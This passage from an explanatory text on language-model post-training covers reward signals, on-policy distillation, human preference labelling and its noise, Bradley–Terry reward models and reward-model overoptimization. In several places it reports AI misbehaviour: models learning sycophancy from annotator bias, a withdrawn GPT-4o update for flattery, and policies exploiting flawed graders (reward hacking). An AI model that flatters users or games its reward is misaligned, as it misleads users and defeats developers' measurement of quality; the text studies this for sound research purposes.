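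This suggests that reinforcement learning needs to change very little in a model. The researchers tested the prediction with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on for each weight matrix. If each rollout gives one bit, a run on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 rollouts each supplies at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 add-on for Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest standard size, has 3 million parameters and reached the same peak accuracy as training all 8 billion. In supervised training on larger datasets, small add-ons ran out of capacity and fell behind full training.

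The match is consistent with one bit per rollout but doesn't prove it, since 3 million parameters could hold far more than 320,000 bits. Thinking Machines also notes that the limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods. An algorithm that trained the model to predict what it will observe, for example, could learn much more from each rollout.

### What the bits are about

Reinforcement learning often improves a language model noticeably within tens of steps, which would be a negligible amount of pretraining. It should be very slow if the number of bits of information in the reward were all that mattered.

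The usual explanation is that the two signals carry information about different things. A reward measures success at the task, so it supplies a small amount of information, nearly all of it relevant to producing correct solutions. Pretraining supplies a huge amount, but most of the information in a web page concerns its wording, its topic and other details that have little to do with any particular task.

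*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) argues that in supervised fine-tuning, a model that imitates a worked solution gets no information about which features made it correct, so it has to learn the phrasing along with the mathematics. With rewards, features that help keep appearing in successful rollouts, while irrelevant ones appear in both successes and failures, so their effects cancel out.

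One experiment limited the trainable part of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 13 numbers, or 208 bits. Before training, the model solved 76% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Reinforcement learning raised this to 91%, and supervised fine-tuning with the same 13 numbers raised it to 83%. With 120 numbers, the results were 95% and 84%. The reinforcement learning run went through 7,500 problems three times with four rollouts each, so its rewards could have supplied up to 90,000 bits. The model gained 15 percentage points while storing at most 208 bits, so at least on this task, the supply of bits did not limit learning.

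The result depends heavily on what the model already knew. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have had the necessary knowledge and only needed to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. It may also have seen similar problems in pretraining. Llama models needed about ten times as many trainable parameters to reach the same performance. All the experiments were in mathematics.

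So the bit count and the reply to it can both be right, but they rest on different premises. Reinforcement learning is inefficient by the bit count only if a bit from a web page is worth roughly as much as a bit from a reward. Ord acknowledges that this may be false. He still worries that training on rewards produces deep skill in the chosen tasks but few of the unplanned abilities that came with larger pretraining runs.

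The case for the reward holds only if the model already succeeds some of the time and is a small change away from doing much better, because a few bits can't teach a language from scratch. The reward must also be correctly specified. If the grader accepts any reply containing "Washington", the bits are just as concentrated, but they train the policy towards the wrong goal, and it can learn the wrong behaviour as quickly as it would have learned the right one.

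### Scoring more than the final answer

Developers can reduce the variance by grading parts of an answer. A process reward scores each step of a solution separately, so a mistake near the end need not lower the score of the correct steps before it. But judging unfinished work is often harder than checking a final answer. The DeepSeek-R1 paper reports that its team struggled to make process rewards useful.

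In on-policy distillation, which DeepSeek used to merge its specialist models, a stronger model (the teacher) scores every token. A token's advantage is its log-probability under the teacher minus its log-probability under the model being trained (the student), so training makes a token less likely when the teacher gives it a lower probability than the student does. Because the student writes the text, it learns to deal with its own mistakes, which would rarely appear in solutions written by the teacher.

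Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student model did the arithmetic without accounting for the ice melting. The teacher's scores penalised the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from that reasoning. A pass-or-fail reward would have penalised every token equally.

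On-policy distillation can save a lot of compute. Thinking Machines cites figures from the Qwen3 team in which reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU hours to raise a model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, from 55.0% to 67.6%. On-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. In its own experiment, Thinking Machines used on-policy distillation to raise a similar model's score from 60% to 70% in about 150 steps. It estimated that reaching the same score by imitating more of a teacher's solutions would have taken 9 to 30 times as much compute.

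The comparison leaves out the training needed to create the teacher, which may have included reinforcement learning. But once a teacher exists, the student can learn even from tasks it never solves. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, recommends the method for tasks too hard for ordinary rewards, as long as the student can produce answers in a usable format.

Even when every token is scored, much of the signal can be redundant. Yao, Dou and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation*, saved 64 rollouts for one problem and trained on progressively longer openings of them, from 128 to 7,168 tokens. Going beyond the first 1,024 tokens barely improved accuracy. The later tokens were just as learnable, but what the student learned from them overlapped with what it learned from the earlier ones. Training on any one block of 1,024 tokens closed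 about 92% of the gap between student and teacher in that block, and between 47% and 70% of the gap in the other blocks.

Scoring every token can even lower accuracy. *DIAL-OPD* (2026) trained a student with 0.6 billion parameters and found that it reached 38.4% accuracy when a random 80% of the tokens were scored, but 30.2% when all of them were. The student may have been too small to learn everything in its teacher's signal. Counting tokens therefore overstates how much a model learns from a dense signal, in distillation and probably in pretraining too.

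Distillation also trains the student to match the teacher rather than to meet the original goal. If the teacher assigns a higher probability to a plausible but wrong solution than to a correct one, its scores push the student towards the error at every token, with very little variance.

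## Human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness

Many of the errors in scores for helpfulness and harmlessness start in the human comparisons that reward models learn from.

### How a preference label is made

An annotator reads a prompt and two answers, then follows written instructions to pick the better one. Many interfaces also ask how much better it is. Lambert describes a common five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work on Claude. The eight-point scale has no middle, so the annotator has to choose. Anthropic, like many other developers, then kept only which answer the annotator preferred. Some projects also collect reasons. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, people could add a note explaining their choice.

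In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used a more careful procedure to compare summaries of Reddit posts. Before seeing the post, each labeler wrote down what the summaries seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that a reader who knew the post might miss. The labeler then read the post and used a nine-point scale to record which summary was better and how confident they were.

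Scoring each answer would provide more information, but scores are hard to compare. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried ratings from 1 to 10 and gave them up. Two good labelers often used the scale differently, and their scores drifted during training as they got used to the policy's new answers.

A comparison avoids these problems but provides less information. It shows only which of two answers the rater judged better, so a wrong answer can win if both are wrong.

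### One prompt, two goals

Suppose a user writes, "I take a blood thinner and my back is killing me. How much ibuprofen can I take tonight?" Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people who take blood thinners. Answer A gives the usual dose and warns about bleeding. Answer B gives no dose and tells the user to ask a pharmacist before taking any.

When one answer does more of what the user asked and another is less likely to lead to an injury, the right label depends on whether helpfulness or harmlessness comes first. During OpenAI's InstructGPT project, Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put helpfulness first when they labeled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A careful labeler could therefore have chosen the first answer for training and the second for evaluation without making a mistake.

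The evaluation instructions included an exception for answers that are much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless. The exception did not apply in "high stakes" areas, and the instructions listed medical advice as one, so B still ranks higher.

But suppose B says only, "I can't give medical advice." A user in pain might then take the tablets anyway, and only answer A mentions the bleeding. To decide which answer is more harmless, the labeler has to guess what the user will do. OpenAI had earlier asked labelers whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. In its final instructions, OpenAI acknowledged that such trade-offs are hard and asked labelers to use their best judgment.

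### How often people agree

The usual measure of label quality is the agreement rate, the share of pairs on which two people choose the same answer. If ties are not allowed, two people choosing at random would agree half the time. The table also includes *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which describes Anthropic's dataset, and *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for following instructions.

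| Source | What people compared | Whose choices | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries of Reddit posts | Labelers with each other | 72% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries of Reddit posts | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Answers to varied prompts | Labelers who produced the training data | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Answers to varied prompts | Labelers who did not | 77.3% |
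| Bai and colleagues | Replies in a conversation | Crowdworkers with researchers | About 63% |
| *HREF* | Answers to instructions | Each of four annotators with the others | 67.0% |

Anthropic's low figure may partly reflect how it chose its workers. It judged them mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, while OpenAI screened its training labelers for agreement with its researchers. Screening can't be the whole explanation, though, because OpenAI had not screened its labelers with the highest agreement.

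The agreement rate also depends on how different the two answers are. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained policy, and about 80% when one came from a weaker model and the other from a person. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) give two examples from the same dataset. In one, 22 votes split evenly between two similar summaries of a question about a road trip. In the other, all 22 votes went to the same summary. Developers usually collect comparisons between answers from the model they are training, so many of the pairs are likely to be similar.

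Allowing ties can lower the agreement rate. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), human annotators comparing research ideas gave the same verdict 44% of the time but chose opposite sides only 10% of the time. In most of the remaining cases, one person saw a difference and the other did not. People could also call a tie in *TaP* (2025), yet they agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs.

The disagreement rate is not the error rate. Quan (2024), in *DMoERM*, writes that agreement of 60–75% puts at least 25% noise into the labels. But two people disagree whenever either one makes a mistake that the other does not. If each is independently right with probability q, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

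$$\text{agreement} = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

An agreement rate of 72% gives a q of 0.83, so each person is wrong 17% of the time, even though two people disagree 28% of the time. The 75% agreement rate implies that each person is wrong about 15% of the time.

This calculation assumes that every pair has a right answer and that all pairs are equally hard. Under those assumptions, 22 labelers would split 11 to 11 about once in 3,500 pairs. The road-trip example suggests instead that people are close to unanimous on some pairs and close to guessing on others.

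Newer datasets show this more clearly because several people judge each pair. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the individual votes in MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Annotators preferred different answers, and at least one had a strong preference, on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists HelpSteer2's successor, HelpSteer3, among the datasets in which a substantial share of pairs have split votes. Such splits limit how accurately any reward model can predict a single person's choice.

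### Asking the same person twice

People could disagree because their tastes consistently differ, or because each person might choose differently the next day. Researchers have to ask the same person the same question again to separate these causes, and few preference datasets include such repeats.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* measured how often people agree with their own earlier judgments. Ten people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, so they did not have to guess what a stranger wanted. Three days later they judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, the overall figure could be off by about ten percentage points. Still, these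 people agreed with themselves about as often as different people agree with each other in other studies.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for repeated items in PRISM, a dataset in which people score replies on a 100-point scale. One annotator saw the user say "Hello" and the model reply with the same greeting and offer of help three times, and scored the reply 10, 50 and 100. Among 683 pairs of nearly identical items, each pair scored by one person, the two scores differed by at least 15 points about 20% of the time.

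They then classified 44 cases in which the repeated item was identical and the scores differed by that much. They called 25 of them non-attitudes, a term from survey research for answers given by people who have no real opinion. Another 14 were constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever stands out. One annotator scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive. These counts cover only the inconsistent cases, so they don't mean that most preference labels reflect no real opinion.

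Some of the inconsistency depends on wording. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings from 0 to 100, one annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of the same request. When two prompts had the same meaning, 16.7% of the annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

The less consistent half of the annotators also rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half did. Part of this link between inconsistency and lower ratings may come from the scale, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that averaging may not remove the effect, but they leave open whether filtering out such annotators would produce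 a better reward model.

### What disagreement means

One response is to treat disagreement as error and try to recover the right label. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that each pair has a true preference that nobody observes directly. Its method jointly estimates that preference and each annotator's reliability, then gives more weight to the comparisons it estimates to be dependable.

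Stiennon and colleagues provide some support for this view. When their researchers discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%, which suggests that many disagreements came from details someone had missed. Some of the rise could also have come from people deferring to a colleague.

*Diverging Preferences* argues that most disagreements are not errors. The researchers read 100 examples of split votes from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of them then independently classified 50 new examples from each dataset. A disagreement can have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

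| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | "Pretend you are a postgresql server": describe one, or act as one? | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 356 words or 53 on choosing a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Two ways of laying out a comparison of hot pots | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | A bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Schrödinger's cat at two technical levels | 10% | 10% |
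| Safety | Whether to describe physical discipline for pets | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways to challenge a loaded question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | An answer that names the wrong algorithm | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influence more than 75% of the disagreements. Errors also contribute, especially in HelpSteer2, where they are involved in almost a quarter of disagreements. The exact shares are uncertain because the three researchers agreed only moderately on the causes (kappa of about 0.59). The method also leaves out pairs on which nobody felt strongly, where careless choices may be more common.

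If annotators disagree because their tastes differ, a majority vote discards information. When three annotators prefer a longer answer and one prefers a shorter one, the label is the same as if all four had preferred the longer one. A soft label records that 75% preferred the longer answer. But Fang and colleagues point out that a standard reward model can represent this split only by giving the two answers closer scores, which is also how it would represent two answers of nearly equal quality.

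The causes in the table explain why reasonable people might disagree, but they do not show that each person's taste is stable. Someone who picks the short necklace answer today might pick the long one another day. To measure how much of the disagreement is lasting, a study would need to have several people judge the same pairs twice.

Kraus and Kroll treat disagreement as error or signal depending on the task. They distinguish between content that anyone can observe, patterns that guidelines can define fairly well, and judgments that draw on personal beliefs. They recommend a small pilot study to find out whether clearer instructions resolve the disagreements, because even personal judgments contain some careless mistakes.

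A single comparison can involve all three. In the ibuprofen example, annotators can see whether answer A mentions bleeding, and guidelines could define what counts as a clear warning. Whether an assistant should give a dose at all depends on how much risk people think adults should be free to take. The annotator's choice doesn't show which of these it was based on.

Removing every disputed label can also make a reward model worse. Stiennon and colleagues found that dropping low-confidence labels made their reward model less accurate, and that dropping workers with poor agreement did not help. Gooding and Mansoor trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons. The set with a range of agreement levels produced the most accurate model, better than the set with the highest agreement. The set with the lowest agreement produced the least accurate model. Pairs that people disagree on therefore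 seem to be useful alongside easier ones, but poor training data by themselves.

### Estimates of label noise

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of noisy labels in several public datasets. The estimates include 38.97% for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data; 47.77% for SHP, which is built from votes on Reddit comments; and 3.58% for HelpSteer, an earlier NVIDIA dataset in which people scored answers.

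The estimates come from Cleanlab, an open-source library for finding suspicious labels. The usual procedure is to train classifiers on different parts of the data, so that each example's label can be predicted by a classifier that did not train on it. Cleanlab then flags examples for which the classifier confidently predicts a different label from the recorded one. The noise estimate is the fraction of examples flagged.

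A flagged label may be correct, because the classifier can make mistakes. If two labels are equally common, a classifier that guesses at random will disagree with about half of them. The 48% for SHP is close to that, so the classifier may have learned very little about what Reddit users vote for.

The classifier may also have learned what most annotators prefer. If most prefer long answers, it will tend to flag the label of someone who sincerely preferred a short one.

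A third possibility is that the test does not suit comparison data. Pan and colleagues train their reward models on one answer at a time, whereas HH-RLHF records which of two answers was better. If the test treated every winner as good and every loser as bad, it would count a poor answer that beat a worse one as an error, even though the annotator chose correctly.

A low estimate can also mislead. If nearly all annotators reward flattery, the classifier will learn to predict this and their labels will look clean. HelpSteer's figure of less than 4% is also weak evidence that people agree, since annotators were divided on 24% of the pairs in its successor. For a better estimate, careful people would have to regrade a random sample of flagged and unflagged labels, and they would still have to decide whose taste counts as correct.

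### Consistent biases

Some biases are so common among annotators that a majority vote preserves them. Lambert lists preferences for longer answers, particular formatting and strong openings. He also lists sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of the truth. He considers length and formatting biases easier to detect and correct than sycophancy.

The bias towards length can exist alongside the disagreements in *Diverging Preferences*. If 60% of people prefer the longer answer and 40% the shorter one, individuals often disagree, but the labels still favor length on average.

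Confident wording may have a similar effect when annotators can't check the facts. An answer that states an ibuprofen dose without qualification can seem more expert than one that explains when the dose is unsafe.

Instructions can counter some of this. OpenAI told its labelers to mark down long, rambling answers, and Anthropic told its workers that "lying isn't helpful". Bai and colleagues think this probably explains why their models became somewhat more honest. But annotators can't apply an instruction against false answers when they don't notice that an answer is false.

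The choice of annotator also involves a trade-off. Annotators who wrote the prompt know what they meant to ask, but may favor answers that agree with them. Other annotators have less reason to favor those answers, but may misread the prompt. OpenAI's labelers usually judged answers to prompts that customers had written, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the labelers may sometimes have misunderstood what the customers wanted.

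Products also collect feedback from users, often through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. These users know what they wanted, but they usually see only one answer, follow no guidelines and click only when they choose to. A thumbs-up for the ibuprofen answer might mean that the answer was accurate, or only that the user liked getting a number. This feedback can also reward flattery, a risk that became public in 2025 when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too sycophantic.

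### Scoring criteria separately

Asking about each goal separately can reduce disagreement. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave a single overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety.

Quan tested whether separate scores also help people agree on the overall choice. Three annotators judged 200 pairs of creative or other written texts, with the pairs randomly divided into two groups. In one group they chose the better text directly, and in the other they scored five criteria, including readability and logic, before choosing. They agreed more often on the individual criteria than on direct overall choices, and scoring the criteria first also raised their agreement on the overall choice. The experiment was small and the two groups contained different pairs, so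 some of the gain could be chance.

Kraus and Kroll warn that criteria can also be so rigid that they stop annotators from using their own understanding of a concept, as in the study of television violence.

Scoring helpfulness and harmlessness separately doesn't settle the ibuprofen question either. Two annotators might agree that answer A is more helpful and answer B is safer, but disagree about which the assistant should give. *Safe RLHF* leaves the balance between helpfulness and safety to be set during training, so the developer makes the choice openly instead of each annotator making it without recording it.

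## Reward models trained on human comparisons

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model by replacing its last layer, which computes next-token probabilities, with a layer that outputs one number.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Annotators record only which answer they prefer, so training has to infer the scores. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes that every answer has a score and that the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer one answer to the other:

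$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice, where w is the winning answer and l the losing one:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

Suppose an annotator compares the two ibuprofen answers and prefers B, which sends the user to a pharmacist. The reward model gives A a score of 0.5 and B a score of 0.2, so it gives B a 43% chance of winning, and the loss is 0.85. The slope of the loss is −0.57 for B's score and +0.57 for A's. If one training step moved each score by the full slope, B would rise to 0.77 and A would fall to −0.07. B's chance of winning would then be 70%, and the loss would be 0.36.

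Each training step changes the reward model's parameters, so it also shifts the scores of answers similar to the ones compared. This lets the model score answers that nobody compared, but it also means that a mistaken label affects the scores of similar answers.

If other annotators prefer A, their labels move the scores in the opposite direction. The two effects balance when the model's probability for each answer matches the share of annotators who chose it. If 73% choose B, its score settles about 1 above A's. If everyone chooses B, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows, so the final gap depends partly on when training stops.

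This loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of 2.3 on one prompt doesn't mean the same as 2.3 on another.

### One scale and no cycles

Fang and colleagues describe an equivalent form of the model, in which an annotator values each answer at its score plus random noise and picks the answer with the higher value. An answer's score is the same for every annotator, and the noise has the same spread for every answer.

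A single reward model fails when people want different things. Suppose 60% of users always prefer long answers and 40% always prefer short ones. The best-fitting model scores long answers 0.41 higher, exactly as it would if every user chose the long answer 60% of the time. A policy that maximizes this score will write long answers for everyone.

A single scale also cannot represent cyclic preferences. Suppose one annotator ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent, yet two of the three annotators prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. To match these votes, A would need to score 0.69 above B, B 0.69 above C, and C 0.69 above A, which is impossible because the three differences must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three answers the same score.

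Even when preferences don't form a cycle, the model's predictions for some pairs determine its prediction for another. If 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, the model has to predict that 88% prefer A to C, even if the actual share is different.

### The ceiling that disagreement sets

OpenAI's training labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. This limits how well any reward model can predict one person's choice.

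Take a pair on which a share q of annotators, at least half, prefers the same answer. Two random annotators agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². A model that always picks the majority's answer matches one random annotator with probability q, and a model that sees only the prompt and the answers can't do better. With m = 2q − 1, the majority's lead over the minority, these become:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1+m^2}{2}, \qquad \text{best accuracy} = \frac{1+m}{2}$$

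An average agreement of 73% therefore means that m² averages 0.46. The ceiling depends on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs:

- If all pairs are equally unclear, m is √0.46, or 0.68, on every pair. The best accuracy is 84%.
- If pairs are either unanimous (m = 1) or coin tosses (m = 0), 46% of them are unanimous. The best accuracy is 0.46 + 0.54/2, or 73%.

Every other mixture falls between these two. Because m lies between 0 and 1, the average of m is at least the average of m² and at most the square root of the average of m².

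The loss has a floor for the same reason. A model reaches the lowest possible loss on a pair by predicting q exactly, and that loss is the entropy of the annotators' choices:

$$L_{\min} = -q\ln q-(1-q)\ln(1-q)$$

If q is 0.84 on every pair, the lowest possible average loss is 0.44 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If instead 54% of pairs are coin tosses and the rest are unanimous, the lowest possible average loss is 0.54 × 0.69, or 0.37 nats, because the loss is 0.69 on a coin toss and zero on a unanimous pair. Guessing gives a loss of 0.69 on every pair, so in either case even a perfect reward model has more than half the loss of guessing.

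On some data, reward models already come close to the accuracy ceiling set by labeler disagreement. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained reward models on Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons of Reddit summaries, and the largest model correctly predicted 79.5% of held-out choices. Those labelers agreed 72% of the time, which puts the ceiling between 72% and 83%, so the model was at most about four points below it. If the held-out pairs are typical, the result also rules out a dataset made up only of pairs on which labelers are unanimous and pairs that split them evenly.

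The ceiling applies to agreement with single labels. A model could still match the majority preference on every pair that has one. The ceiling also doesn't apply to a test whose answers someone has checked.

### Flipped labels

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, tested how random labeling errors affect a reward model's accuracy. They swapped the winner and the loser in a random share of the training pairs from four public datasets, then trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They report that accuracy fell little until 30–40% of the labels were flipped. With 30% flipped, 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept more than 90% of their best accuracy. The worst, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, kept 79%.

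These percentages look better than they are because guessing gets half the pairs right. A model whose accuracy fell from 70% to 55% would keep 79% of its accuracy but lose three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

A reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss can tolerate some flipped labels. If a share q of annotators prefers an answer and a share p of labels flips, the share of recorded labels favoring that answer is p + (1 − 2p)q. With a preference of 90% and a flip rate of 30%, the recorded preference is 66%. The majority stays the same for any flip rate below half, so with enough data the model still ranks the two answers correctly. But in this example, the gap between their scores falls from 2.20 to 0.66.

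Shen and colleagues saw this loss of confidence as they flipped more labels, with the predicted probabilities clustering around 50%. Accuracy doesn't reflect this change because it depends only on which side of 50% each prediction falls. The calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, fell from 0.183 to 0.086 on one dataset when 30% of labels were wrong. This suggests that the model trained on the original labels had been overconfident.

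Random label flips are the least harmful kind of labeling error. Real mistakes depend on the example and are more common on complex or ambiguous prompts (Pan et al.). If 30% of all labels were wrong and every wrong label favored a flattering answer, most labels could be wrong on comparisons that include a flattering answer, and the reward model would then learn to reward flattery.

### What benchmark accuracy predicts

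Developers usually compare reward models by their accuracy on a benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests them on 1,865 prompts in six areas. In five of these, the model has to score one good answer above three bad ones, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The sixth area covers questions with several right answers. The best overall score the paper lists is 84.1, from Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter model. It scored 96.7 on safety but 77.6 on mathematics and 66.3 on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". The general-purpose models on the list date from 2025, so newer graders may well do better.

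These scores are consistent with the ceiling for single labels because Malik and colleagues left out many of the pairs on which people would disagree. They did so by mostly checking which answers were right, using code, manual review or two language models that had to agree.

A reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts its performance much better in some uses than in others. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way, with 16 answers per prompt, and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and performance on other tasks.

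One study used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning with PPO, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on a set of tasks. Weak reward models produced weak policies, but decent ones, with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5, all produced policies that scored about 60. Some reward models with top benchmark scores produced much worse policies because they were built from a different model than the policy or trained on different prompts.

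Other studies found that more accurate reward models don't reliably produce better policies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the best reward models, a higher score on the original RewardBench went with a worse policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* trained four policies with each of 13 reward models. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement was below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative. Ignoring mistakes on answers that scored below the policy's average, since training makes those answers less probable anyway, usually made accuracy a better predictor, but still a weak one.

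Reinforcement learning differs from best-of-n in two ways that may explain the gap. It moves the policy towards answers unlike those in the benchmark, and it depends on the size of score differences as well as their order.

### Models that agree only on familiar answers

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of T5, an older Google language model, at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the sample of text. They then trained five reward models from each copy on the same comparisons, again with different seeds. For each task and size, the 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on held-out pairs, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point on summaries and on helpfulness.

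Two reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. Some of those disagreements may not matter, because several of the answers could be equally good. The scores are stronger evidence of error, because models with a different pretraining seed rated the chosen answers well below the score from the model that chose them. Models with the same pretraining seed rated those answers higher than the different-seed models did, which suggests that they shared some of the choosing model's mistakes.

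As the policy changed during reinforcement learning, the reward models' rankings of its answers diverged further, especially when the KL penalty was weak. The human comparisons had determined the scores only for familiar kinds of answers, so the scores for new kinds depended on incidental differences in how each reward model was trained.

### Overoptimization

Overoptimization means raising the score an imperfect reward model gives until the true quality of the outputs falls. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

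Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first detailed measurements of overoptimization, using OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. They used 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimized policies against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

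The proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy, and found that these curves fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

The coefficient α describes the initial gain, and β describes the damage from the proxy's errors. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For example, if α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would be at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from runs with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

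Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely more accurate than guessing. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. A KL penalty made the gold score stop rising earlier without improving the best score available at a given distance, so its effect was like stopping training early.

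The fall in quality can't come from ordinary random error alone. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Gao and colleagues show that the expected true gain is then a fixed fraction of the proxy gain:

$$\frac{\text{Var(true score)}}{\text{Var(true score)}+\text{Var(noise)}}$$

If true quality and noise have equal variance, half of every gain in reward is a gain in true quality, and optimization never lowers true quality. True quality can fall only if the noise produces extreme values more often or the errors depend on properties of the answers.

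The gold labels were correct by construction, so the experiment measured only the proxy's errors in learning from them. Any bias that real annotators share would add to those errors, and a gold score trained on their choices would not reveal it.

Later work found the same rise and fall without a separate reward model. In a 2024 study of methods such as DPO, cited in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* and other recent papers, a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimized less than a 1-billion-parameter one. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), collecting new comparisons on the policy's latest answers and retraining the reward model slows overoptimization, but each round helps less than the one before.

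Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, M, and the allowed KL divergence, K:

$$\text{gain} \propto \sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

If the number of comparisons, M, is the limiting factor, increasing it from 1,000 to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. The formula also implies that developers should let the policy move further as they collect more data, but only in proportion to the logarithm of M.

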